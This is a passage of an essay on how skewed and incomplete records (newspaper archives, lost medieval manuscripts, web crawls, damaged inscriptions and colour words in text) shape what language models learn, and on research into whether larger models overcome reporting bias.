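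A model trained on the index would learn mostly about the company's men, while one trained on the wills could learn that many other people lived in the company's settlements. The model trained on the wills would still learn about enslaved people largely through the descriptions of notaries and owners.

The premise is much more plausible for particulars. The laws of Saint-Domingue are evidence that people ran away, but we can't learn from them the name of a woman whose escape nobody wrote down, or what she told her children. A trace is also useful only to a reader who can interpret it. To infer from the laws that people ran away, a model would need to have learned from other cases that governments seldom ban things that never happen.

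### Counting what is lost

Newspapers are well suited to measuring losses because Victorian publishers and advertisers wanted lists of them. The British Newspaper Archive, a commercial collection built with the British Library, holds more than 92 million scanned pages. Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) report in *Whose news?* that this is still less than 20% of the library's newspapers. They also estimate that by 2021 about 20% of the newspaper titles once printed in Britain had been digitised in some form, and that the proportion was lower for the later decades of the nineteenth century.

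Beelen and colleagues used Mitchell's Newspaper Press Directory, a guide for advertisers first published in 1846, to find out which titles were missing. The directory gave each paper's price, place of publication and declared politics. They matched its entries to the digitised titles and compared the political make-up of the two lists year by year.

| Declared politics | Share of digitised titles compared with share in the directories |
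|---|---|
| Liberal | About 10 percentage points too high for almost the whole period |
| Conservative | Too high, but by less |
| Neutral | Too low, especially from 1850 to 1875, generally by around 5 points |
| Independent | Too low, especially from 1875 to 1900, generally by around 5 points |

Early digitisation projects probably favoured partisan papers without meaning to. They chose long-running, "serious" papers from different regions, and these tended to take sides in politics. Later projects served people researching their families and home towns, and they digitised many more Neutral papers. A historian using an early version of the collection would have seen a more partisan press than one using it today.

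The mix of papers affects which subjects a model would be trained on. Distinctive words in Conservative papers included "gentry" and "earl", while those in Liberal papers included "miner" and "people". Beelen and colleagues also found that software misread the distinctive words of Liberal, Neutral and cheaper papers more often, possibly because of poor paper and ink. The choice of titles favours Liberal papers, but the quality of the text favours Conservative and expensive ones, and nobody has worked out the combined effect on a model.

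The directory is imperfect too, because publishers exaggerated their reach to attract advertisers and Mitchell left out several suffragette publications that the digital collection now includes. The comparison also counts titles rather than copies or readers. Most Victorians were working-class but few papers were written for them, so even a perfectly proportional sample of newspapers would be poor evidence of working-class opinion.

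Online collections seldom show such gaps. Beelen and colleagues complain that library search pages give an impression of completeness. Finn and Khosrowi (2025), in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, worry that chatbots built on archives will make this worse, because a fluent answer can hide that its sources are incomplete and that other people selected them.

### Estimating lost books

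No list from the time records all the stories of medieval Europe, so scholars have to estimate the losses from the stories that survive. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species in a forest. If most of the species they find turn up dozens of times, they have probably found nearly all of them, but if many turn up only once, they have probably missed others.

Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to heroic and chivalric tales in *Forgotten Books*. They treated each story as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. Let $f_1$ be the number of stories that survive in exactly one manuscript, $f_2$ the number that survive in exactly two, and $f_0$ the unknown number that survive in none. The estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao devised, is

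$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The formula follows from a simple model of survival. Suppose the number of surviving manuscripts of story $i$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda_i$, which is a standard description of counts of independent, rare events. The expected numbers of stories with no, one and two manuscripts are then

$$f_0=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad f_1=\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad f_2=\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i^2}{2}\,e^{-\lambda_i}$$

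The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that $f_1^2$ is at most $2f_0f_2$, and dividing by $2f_2$ gives the estimator. The two sides are equal if every story had the same chance of surviving. If some stories were much more likely to be lost than others, the true loss is larger than the estimate.

For example, suppose that 100 stories survive, 40 of them in only one manuscript each and 20 in two. The formula gives a minimum of $40^2/(2\times 20)=40$ lost stories, so there were originally at least 140, of which at most about 71% survive.

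Kestemont and colleagues estimated that about 68% of medieval stories in six languages survive, but only about 9% of the manuscripts. By their estimates, around 80% of the Irish stories survive but fewer than 40% of the English ones. Anyone who judged medieval storytelling by the surviving books would therefore underrate the English contribution.

This is a direct counterexample to the idea that lost things leave no trace. The survivors contain information about how many stories vanished, although not about their plots. But the method counts only lost stories that somebody had written down, so it misses the archival silence around tales that were only ever told aloud.

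### The web as an archive

Most training text comes from the web, where losses happen faster and developers can measure some of them directly. The most obvious skew is in language. In Common Crawl's statistics for its 2025 releases, English was the main language of more than 40% of pages, while Hindi, which some 600 million people speak, accounted for about 0.2%. A developer who keeps only English pages reduces the recording rate of Hindi text to zero. A model trained on those pages can still learn about Hindi speakers, because some of them write in English and other people write about them, but it learns from a much smaller and less typical group of writers.

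*When Online Content Disappears* (Pew Research Center, 2024) also found that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Among pages from the whole decade, a quarter were gone. These figures measure loss from the live web, not from training data. Pew sampled pages from Common Crawl's archives, so a crawler had visited every vanished page in the sample before it disappeared, and the study could not include pages that no crawler had reached.

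Publishers increasingly restrict crawlers. A website can post a robots.txt file that sets out which pages crawlers may collect, although crawlers can ignore it. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used training set made from Common Crawl. By spring 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4 and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Most of the increase came within a single year. Copies collected earlier still exist, so the resulting gap is mainly in newer material.

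Opt-outs also leave deliberate gaps in the record, though often for commercial reasons. Klein and colleagues think writers and artists should control the use of their work and be paid fairly for it, but they acknowledge that researchers can't use a model to learn about a group if its training data included none of that group's writing.

Filters then remove much of what crawlers collect. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied whose pages filters remove, using 10.3 million self-descriptions from the "about" pages of websites. They identified what the site owners did and where they came from, then ran the pages through ten filters for quality and for English. Some quality filters favoured particular subjects, and the English filters missed English writing from some parts of the world. A filter can therefore change the mix of people in a training set even if it wasn't designed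 to select by author.

Finally, models now write a large share of new web pages. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and reported in 2025 that machines had written about half of those published since late 2024. Ahrefs, another such firm, checked 900,000 pages that first appeared in April 2025 and found some machine-written text in 74% of them, but judged only 2.5% to be entirely machine-written. The firms looked at different kinds of page and used different definitions, and detectors make mistakes, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for the web as a whole.

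Machine-written text makes the record larger without necessarily adding observations of the world. If a model has learned from books that mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, it can produce a thousand new pages with the same skew, and a later crawler may collect them as if a thousand people had written them. Low-temperature sampling would exaggerate the skew. But a page that reports something new that an AI system measured, calculated or proved can add new information to the record, just as a person's report can.

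## The case that the world can be inferred from a skewed record

The third position on what generative models learn is that a reader who knows how a record of text or pictures is skewed, or can work it out, can correct for the skew. Pollsters do this with samples of voters, which are rarely fair. If young people answer the phone half as often as older people, a pollster can count each young person's answer twice. The totals will then be about right, as long as the young people who answer think like those who don't.

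### Undoing the skew

In the banana example, the correction was to divide each colour's share of the record by its recording rate and rescale:

$$p_i=\frac{q_i/r_i}{\sum_j q_j/r_j}$$

Yellow had about 15% of the colour mentions and a recording rate of 1%, so dividing 0.15 by 0.01 gives 15. Green had about 85% of the mentions and a rate of 50%, so dividing 0.85 by 0.5 gives 1.7. Yellow's share of the bananas is therefore 15 out of 16.7, or about 90%.

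Without the rates, the same colour counts fit very different worlds, depending on how much more readily writers mention green than yellow.

| How many times likelier a writer is to mention the colour of a green banana than a yellow one | Implied share of yellow bananas |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 500 | 99% |

Even a rough idea of the rates lets us rule out many possibilities. If we knew only that the ratio was between 10 and 500, we could conclude that most bananas are yellow, though not how large the majority is.

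If nobody ever writes about brown bananas, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the text is consistent with any number of them. Very low rates also make the estimate unreliable. If writers mention one brown banana in a million, the formula counts each mention as a million bananas, even if the mention is a joke or a typing error.

We can learn the rates from an independent measurement, and measuring one thing may help with others. For example, a survey of how often people see yellow bananas also gives some idea of how often writers leave out the usual colour of a lemon. We can also learn the rates from general rules. Knext, the program that concluded from an idiom that pigs may fly, found nearly a million pieces of evidence that people can have eyes, but under 1,600 that they can have spleens. Gordon and Van Durme describe a later version that overrode such counts with a rule that nearly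 all members of a class have its body parts. But someone had to supply that rule, and it did not help with other kinds of claim, such as what people own.

### What sentences take for granted

Text also contains clues to what it leaves out. People seldom write that humans have two legs, but someone who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes it. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for such presuppositions, which are beliefs that a speaker expects the listener to share, and for reports of surprise. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" would be odd to say if dropped glasses never broke, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day.

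Programs in 2013 needed hand-written patterns to find these sentences. Training pushes a language model to learn from them without such patterns, because a model that has learned that glasses break can better predict what follows "I dropped the glass, but".

Such clues indicate the direction of a correction better than its size. We can't infer how many people have one leg from "Both my legs hurt", and we can conclude from "Molly handed me a blue pencil" only that pencils are probably not always blue.

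Readers can also learn from what a writer leaves out. Gordon and Van Durme describe research at Oregon State University that starts from how people mention nationality. Writers who call someone a Canadian rarely add that she was born in Canada, but they do write "an Egyptian-born Canadian". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the Canadians in a newspaper were born in Canada, and reporters give the birthplace for 5% of them and 60% of those born abroad. Then only a quarter of the printed birthplaces are in Canada. But a reader who knows the reporters' habits can infer that a Canadian whose birthplace isn't given has about a 90% chance of having been born in Canada.

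All these clues reveal what people expect, and people can expect things that are false. A novelist who describes a family as "poor but honest" implies that poor people are usually dishonest. A model that treated this phrase like the one about the glass would learn a prejudice. Some knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once, may also be too basic for people to mention even indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme conclude that, at worst, reporting bias could set an upper limit on how much human knowledge anyone can learn from text.

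### Meaning from the habits of speakers

One can also infer what people meant from their text by using a theory of how they choose what to say. The clearest example concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", so a speaker who has said the first has little reason to add the second.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that habits like this can be enough to recover entailment from the probabilities of texts. Their imaginary speakers prefer sentences that tell the listener something new, and they dislike long ones. Write $p(xy)$ for the probability that a text begins with sentence $x$ followed by sentence $y$, and $p(x\$)$ for the probability that it consists of $x$ alone. Then $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

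$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

The left side compares adding $y$ after $x$ with stopping after $x$. If $x$ entails $y$, adding $y$ tells the listener nothing new, and only its length affects how likely the speaker is to add it. The right side makes the same comparison for repeating $y$ after $y$, which is certain to tell the listener nothing new. So the two sides are equal when $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it is after itself. In a later erratum, the researchers added that some rare pairs of nearly contradictory sentences may also pass the test.

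The proof assumes a model that knows the exact probability of every text. Estimating these probabilities by counting would take an enormous corpus. Merrill and colleagues calculated that it would need about $10^{10}$ sentences to cover four-word sentences, roughly as many as in OpenAI's GPT-3 training data, and about $10^{17}$ to cover ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of a text it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that the estimates would be good enough. People almost never say the same sentence twice in a row, so training hardly penalises a model for getting $p(yy)$ wrong.

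Two of the researchers worked with others to test this on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They used sets of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The models' probabilities separated entailed pairs from the rest, though imperfectly, and better language models generally separated them more clearly on the broad collections of sentences. But the theory predicts that speakers avoid entailed sentences, and the models gave such sentences relatively high probabilities. The original version of the test worked better only for some narrow cases, such as sentences with "and" or "or".

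A likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues took six-sentence passages from books, news, reviews and other sources, and checked how often the last sentence followed from the five before it. After checking by hand, they found that it did so between 0.24% and 1.88% of the time, depending on the source. Under a cautious assumption about how informative an alternative sentence would be, the 2022 theory allows a rate of at most $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. Some writers repeated a point for emphasis, such as a reviewer who complained twice that his beer came with a lemon. Others summed up or drew a conclusion.

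The text contained information about meaning, but the theory of how people had produced it was wrong, which reversed the answer. Someone who applied the 2022 test to ordinary English without checking would have sorted many pairs backwards. The labelled pairs, an independent measurement, showed which way round the test should go.

Merrill and colleagues also proved in 2022, without assuming any particular theory of speakers, that text probabilities are enough to recover a relation such as entailment if, whenever two possible sets of meanings differ on that relation, some text is more probable under one than under the other. Recovery is impossible if two such sets make every text equally probable. This is the earlier condition about traces, applied to the meanings of sentences. The proof shows that a recovery method exists but doesn't provide one.

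Even a perfect method would recover meanings rather than facts. A model can learn that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" without learning how many people have cats. The speakers in the proof also say what they believe, so the text will reflect any mistake they all share.

### Separating what is there from what people mention

A caption comes with a picture, which is a second source of evidence about the same scene. Misra and colleagues trained a program to use both. For each picture and each of the 1,000 most common words in a collection of captions, it estimated the chance that the thing was present and the chance that a person would mention it if it was. Training compared only the combined prediction with the real captions. If nobody mentioned a bicycle, the program could still estimate a high chance that the bicycle was there, as long as it estimated a low chance that anyone would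 mention it.

If a caption doesn't mention a bicycle, there may be no bicycle in the picture, or the writer may not care about bicycles. Captions alone can't show which, but the program's design helps separate the two explanations. Its main version detected objects in small regions of a picture but used the whole scene to estimate whether people would mention them. Training also began with the assumption that people mention everything that is there and nothing else.

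Misra and colleagues give the example of a Vespa scooter that somebody described as yellow and a picture of bananas whose colour nobody mentioned. A program that learns to recognise yellow from scooters can then find it in bananas, because people mention the colour often enough in one context to make up for how rarely they mention it in the other.

They checked the program's estimates against full hand-made labels for 73 kinds of object. They scored the estimates by mean average precision, which is high when a program ranks the pictures containing an object above the rest.

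| How the program learned | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| From captions, treating unmentioned objects as absent | 63.7 |
| From captions, with separate estimates of presence and mention | 66.8 |
| From the hand-made labels | 76.3 |

The separation closed about a quarter of the gap between learning from captions and learning from the full labels. The improvement looks much larger on Flickr photographs, from 5.7 to 11.2, but that comparison treated users' own tags as the correct answers. It therefore measures how well the program predicts what people tag, not what is in the pictures.

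What caption writers mention also depends on context. They have reason to mention a fence between a bear and a person, but usually not one at a football match. When Misra and colleagues gave each word a fixed rate that ignored the picture, most of the improvement disappeared. A correction that used one recording rate for all fences would therefore miss much of the skew. Even a program that found every object in every picture would miss scenes that nobody had photographed.

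### Facts that no document states

Text-only models can't check documents against pictures, but they can compare documents with each other. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can work out a fact that no single document states. They replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random numbers, such as City 50337. They then trained GPT-3.5 further on 25,225 short examples giving the distances and directions between these cities and others, with some random error in the distances. The cities that kept their names were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the renamed ones, so no example could give away the answer by naming a close neighbour.

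Afterwards the researchers asked the models which city each number stood for, without showing them the distances again or letting them reason in writing. Across ten training runs, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also answer questions about the city. When asked which of five dishes people commonly eat there, with the four wrong ones taken from nearby countries, they gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4 did better. A model that saw up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, without the extra training, did no better than the baseline.

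In another task, each document reported a single flip of a coin that landed on one side either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model has to combine many documents. Every model preferred the answer 80%, whichever coin it had trained on. But models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly, and Treutlein and colleagues could use this difference to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had learned the difference between the coins, even though many would have given the wrong answer if asked.

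These experiments are direct evidence that a model can represent more than what somebody wrote down. But the models' task was much easier than inferring the world from a skewed record. The researchers had removed a name but left hundreds of accurate clues to it, and the instructions told the models that each number stood for a real city. The clues also had no gaps of the kind that arise when people leave out what seems too obvious or too embarrassing to mention.

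One failure is closer to the real problem. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 mistook it for Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul, so a lack of precision doesn't explain the mistake. Treutlein and colleagues attribute it to a strong tendency, left over from the original training, to expect well-known cities. In terms of Bayes' rule, the distances favoured Ankara, but the model's starting odds favoured Istanbul by more. Those odds probably came from how often people write about each city, which would mean that the skew in the record outweighed the evidence needed to correct it.

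### Filling gaps in inscriptions

Historians often fill gaps in damaged Roman inscriptions by looking for parallels, which are other inscriptions with similar wording, purpose or origin. Aeneas, a model that Google DeepMind developed with the University of Nottingham and other partners, looks for parallels in a collection of more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions. It suggests missing letters, a date and a place of origin, and lists the parallels so that a historian can check them.

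According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), Aeneas included the correct restoration in its first 20 suggestions 73% of the time for gaps of up to ten characters. That fell to 58% when the length of the gap was unknown. Aeneas assigned 72% of inscriptions to the correct Roman province out of 62, and its dates were within 13 years of the ranges historians had given.

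In *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (Assael et al., 2025), 23 historians worked on 60 inscriptions with and without help from the model Aeneas. They found the parallels it suggested to be useful starting points in 90% of cases. With Aeneas, they were better at restoring inscriptions and working out where they came from than either the historians or the model alone. So the model had found something useful in the surviving texts that the experts had not already thought of.

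Aeneas can also show when the evidence allows more than one answer. Historians disagree about when the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements was written. The model gave two clusters of likely dates for this text, a small one around 10 to 1 BCE and a larger one between 10 and 20 CE, which match the two main scholarly views. In Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, the computer scientist Yannis Assael describes the system as "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty".

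Inscriptions suit this method because so many of them follow formulas. Roman epitaphs often open with the same dedication to the spirits of the dead, so a model that supplies the usual words will usually be right. The name of the dead person is harder to restore, because the most common name of the period is only a good guess unless other words or documents point to it.

How well a model can infer missing text also depends on what caused the damage. Rain wears away letters regardless of their meaning, so surviving inscriptions are a fair guide to the missing ones. But Romans also chiselled out the names of disgraced emperors. A model that filled such a gap with the most common name in similar places it had seen would tend to choose an emperor who had not been disgraced. To do better, it would have to treat the damage itself as evidence about the missing name, as a historian does.

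### Filling gaps in lives

The literary scholar Saidiya Hartman has worked with much larger gaps. Archives of the Atlantic slave trade contain very little about most of the people it enslaved, and most of that comes from enslavers. In 2008 Hartman proposed a method called critical fabulation, which uses storytelling to explore what might have happened to them. The writer stays close to the surviving evidence, describes the conditions that kept someone out of the record, and doesn't present the story as fact.

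Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, tested whether language models could help with work of this kind. They used a collection of Black writing from the early 1700s onwards, much of it unpublished or hard to obtain. To rule out memorisation, they searched the public training data of the model OLMo 2 and kept 156 people who appeared there rarely or not at all. They used OpenAI's o3 to turn the documents about each person into a timeline, typically of about six events. They then hid one event at a time and asked 19 models to supply it from the others, with the range of dates as a hint.

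Most models succeeded less than half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-chat achieved the best result, 59.7%, with a prompt meant to encourage creative answers and a hint about the type of event. On average, models did best on a person's roles, such as an occupation (44.8%), and worst on thoughts and opinions (24.9%).

A program counted an answer as a success if it was similar enough to the real event, using a threshold that the researchers had set to match a history student's judgments. A model could therefore succeed by giving an event typical of people in similar circumstances. The pattern of results suggests that this happened fairly often. Someone's occupation is often easy to guess from the rest of their life, but a change of mind is not. In addition, 38.5% of the events were missed by at least 15 of the 19 models, as one would expect if they were all making the same obvious guess.

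But the models were using details of the particular person's life, not just producing stock biographies. When Sui and colleagues hid two or three neighbouring events instead of one, the answers became less similar to what had really happened, so the surrounding events had been helping.

A deeper problem with both the inscriptions and the timelines is that researchers can score a restoration only if they know the right answer. The hidden events in these timelines came from documents that somebody had written and kept. A pollster who reaches too few young people can count their answers twice, but this works only if the ones who answer resemble the ones who don't, and lost documents often don't resemble the survivors. A family that burned a grandmother's letters because of what she had confessed in them may have kept her recipes and Christmas cards. Even if a model restored a missing Christmas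 card almost perfectly, we wouldn't know how well it could guess what she had confessed.

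## Do larger language models still repeat what people bother to write?

Most of what is missing from text is ordinary knowledge that people leave out because everyone already has it, such as the usual colour of a banana. That makes it easy to check whether a model has learned it. Researchers have asked language models of very different sizes questions about this kind of knowledge, and the answers have changed a good deal since 2020.

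### What people leave unsaid

Under Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers should say as much as the conversation needs and no more. Listeners expect this, so stating the obvious can mislead them as well as bore them. For example, if a wedding guest wrote home that the bride was breathing, the family would wonder what had happened to her.

Gordon and Van Durme measured the effect in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.84 million times and "breathed" only 0.73 million, though a person takes about 20,000 breaths a day. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time", although some of those matches presumably came from sentences like "it was late". "Won the race" was more than six times as common as "lost the race", though most races have more losers than winners.

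For crashes, they could compare the text with official American figures for 2006. The last column below gives the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of a crash in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 388,000 | 1.75 million | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,000 | 0.27 million | 2.7 |
| Plane | 79.7 million | 0.60 million | 7,300 |

The text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, but motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile. Mentions per crash don't measure true recording rates, because people also write about crashes in films, other countries and other years, and thousands of pages can cover the same crash. But a plane crash received about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash, and no plausible correction would eliminate that difference.

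Gordon and Van Durme offered five hypotheses about what people mention. One is that people omit what listeners already expect. But people do mention unsurprising things that they care about. Someone reporting on a forest fire will say how many houses it destroyed, and someone describing a stranger may well mention brown hair. People also leave out unusual things that are trivial, like a scratch on somebody's left arm. The skew also depends on the genre, since sports pages and financial newspapers over-report different things. Finally, some knowledge, such as that nobody can walk through a wall, is too basic for people to state.

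Most of these habits make a fact rare in text without removing it, so a model trained on enough text could still learn it. The last hypothesis is more worrying because a recording rate close to zero stays close to zero however much text a developer collects.

### Small models exaggerated the skew

In 2013 programs learned general knowledge from text largely by extracting statements and counting them. By 2020 neural language models could generalise across contexts. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested whether this removed the problem in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They gave the models openings such as "The person is" and measured how strongly each one favoured various verbs. They then compared these scores with published statistics on how often Americans experience the actions and events those verbs describe.

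The models came closer to reality than word counts did for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but were further from it overall. On a measure of the distance between two distributions, where zero means identical, the counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. The models did worse mainly because they overestimated rare events. BERT greatly overestimated dying, perhaps because it had trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. This resembles Cyc's mistake about everyone born before 1900. RoBERTa, which had trained on web text, overestimated murders and arrests. When Shwartz and Choi asked GPT-2 what happened to a man who received a parking ticket, he was arrested in some of its continuations.

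The test was a little unfair, because the prompt "The person is" isn't a question about how often people do things. A model that continues it with "dying" may be reasonably predicting how a written sentence would continue. Shwartz and Choi themselves pointed out that the scores aren't frequencies, though people often use them as a proxy for plausibility.

They also trained BERT and RoBERTa further on more than a million Wikipedia sentences that mention the colour of something. The larger version of BERT's accuracy at filling in the colour in other Wikipedia sentences rose from 56% to 70%. But when the sentence was about a tasty banana, the larger versions of both models now put green first, because they had become better at predicting Wikipedia's text, which misrepresents the colour of bananas.

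### Colour before and after scale

Wikipedia can't be used to measure its own skew, so Paik and colleagues compared models with CoDa, their survey in which crowdworkers reported how often they saw 521 objects in each of eleven colours. Every batch of objects included spinach, and the researchers rejected anyone who did not rate it as mostly green. They then sorted the objects into those with one typical colour, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that can be almost any colour, such as shirts.

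As Grice's maxim would predict, books named a colour in about 20% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, but in under 6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour. Paik and colleagues tested 14 text-only models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On average, the models' colour rankings correlated at about 0.63 with the text counts but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgments. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand.

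A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the colour test on much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* The title refers to a thought experiment in which an octopus learns language from people's messages without ever seeing life on land. For each object, they gave the model a prompt such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and measured the probability of each of the eleven colours as the next word. They did this with zero, one or five examples of other objects and their typical colours. The table gives the results with five examples.

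| Source of the answer | Parameters | Typical colour correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with text counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text counts | – | 36.3% | 0.44 | 1 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.35 billion | 20.5% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 43.8% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
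| PaLM | 62 billion | 58.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 64.9% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

(The GPT-3 sizes are outside estimates, because OpenAI had not published them.)

As GPT-3 grew, its correlation with the text counts rose and then levelled off, while its correlation with people's colour judgements kept rising. For PaLM, a Google model, the correlation with the counts fell slightly from the start. For objects with one typical colour, whose colour writers should be least likely to mention, the text counts were right 43.9% of the time, and the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models were right more than 80% of the time. These scores may understate the largest models' accuracy. Of ten remaining PaLM mistakes the researchers examined, nine were debatable, such as calling mangoes yellow when the crowdworkers had favoured orange.

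The plateau depends on the examples, however. Without any, the correlation with text counts kept rising with size in both families, and the largest PaLM model named the typical colour only 42.6% of the time. The five examples showed that the question was about typical colours without giving any information about bananas, so the model must already have learned the right answer in training and needed a clearer question to produce it. Single words mattered in the same way, because the models had learned that people complete sentences differently after "most", "some" and "no". With no examples, the largest GPT-3 model chose the typical colour 55.5% of the time after "most", 27.3% after "some" and 14.0% after "no".

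Liu and colleagues cautioned that larger models may have improved because they are better at using longer passages that state the usual colour, which counts of two- or three-word phrases such as "green banana" would miss. A gardening page, for example, might explain over several sentences that bananas turn yellow as they ripen. The researchers also took their counts from Google Books and Wikipedia and did not examine the models' training text, though they doubted that this difference could account for scores above 80%.

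If longer passages explain the result, the larger models were still right about the world, but they would have learned it from what somebody had written rather than by inferring what everyone had left unsaid. Either way, the result undermines Paik and colleagues' broader conclusion about text. The text contained the information, but small models failed to learn it because people rarely wrote it down.

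### Impossible events and unlikely ones

A banana's colour is a fairly simple fact, and a model could learn it as an association between two words. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested models on pairs of sentences that contain the same words, so such associations help less. In one pair, a teacher buys a laptop or a laptop buys a teacher. In another, a nanny tutors a boy or a boy tutors a nanny. A model passed if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

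| Implausible version of the event | People | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly impossible (the laptop buys the teacher) | 100% | 93% to 98% |
| Unlikely (the boy tutors the nanny) | 95% | 74% to 84% |

Reporting bias would produce this pattern. Writers have no reason to mention a laptop buying a teacher, since it never happens. A boy who tutors his nanny makes a better story than a nanny who tutors a boy, so people write about the unlikely event disproportionately often. But the unlikely pairs are also harder because their two sentences are closer in plausibility. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the plausible and implausible sentences 0.78 apart on average in the first group and only 0.38 in the second.

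Kauf and colleagues compared seven models of increasing size. Even the smallest did well on the impossible events, and performance on the unlikely ones rose steadily with size. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, still did worse than people. Larger models could still improve, since GPT-3 and PaLM made their big gains on colour well above that size. Kauf and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-3 and models refined after their initial training. They also scored models by the probability of a sentence, which depends partly on how common its words are. A model might do better if asked directly which event was more likely.

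### What blind people learn about colour

People who are blind from birth also have to learn about colour from language. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

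Colour was also the easiest feature for sighted people to describe. Kim and colleagues reasoned that if blind people learned mainly from descriptions, they should have done best on colour. They concluded that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that it is black, because birds vary in colour.

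Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that people may not bother to name a colour even when they find it easy to name. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the same animals. For 23 of the 30, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one, as in "white elephant", and only a quarter of all colour mentions gave the typical colour. Subtitles are a rough guide to what blind people hear, since a parent may well tell a blind child that elephants are grey. But the finding removes the main reason for thinking that blind people don't rely on descriptions, because they could be learning from a skewed sample of them.

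Language reliably passes on some knowledge of colour. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, note that many people who are blind from birth associate red with heat and blue with cold, much as sighted people do. An object's usual colour is harder for people to learn from language. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, cite earlier work in which all the sighted participants but only half the blind ones called bananas yellow. By contrast, a text-only version of GPT-4 correctly gave brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. The most likely reason is the amount of text. If an axolotl's colour is stated once in a hundred million words, a person may never hear it, but a model's training text of trillions of words will include it thousands of times.

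Hauptman and colleagues then asked how many colours various manufactured objects have, which people seldom state. Blind participants said that a fairy-tale book has more colours than an instruction manual, and explained that colours hold a child's attention. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group. GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people, so text contains considerable information even about this. However, GPT-4 was far off on some objects, such as tape for scrapbooks. Its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen usually have a base color", which is how sighted people write, although GPT-4 had never seen a manual.

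### Where current models still go wrong

Larger models have largely overcome people's tendency to leave out typical properties, at least for familiar things and clearly worded questions. People rarely mention these properties, but they do so often enough for a large model to learn them. Models have also become better at reproducing associations that vary from person to person, though less completely. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (Fukushima, 2024) compared models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o with more than 10,000 Japanese participants. Newer models were better at predicting which word people would choose for a colour, but still differed systematically from people.

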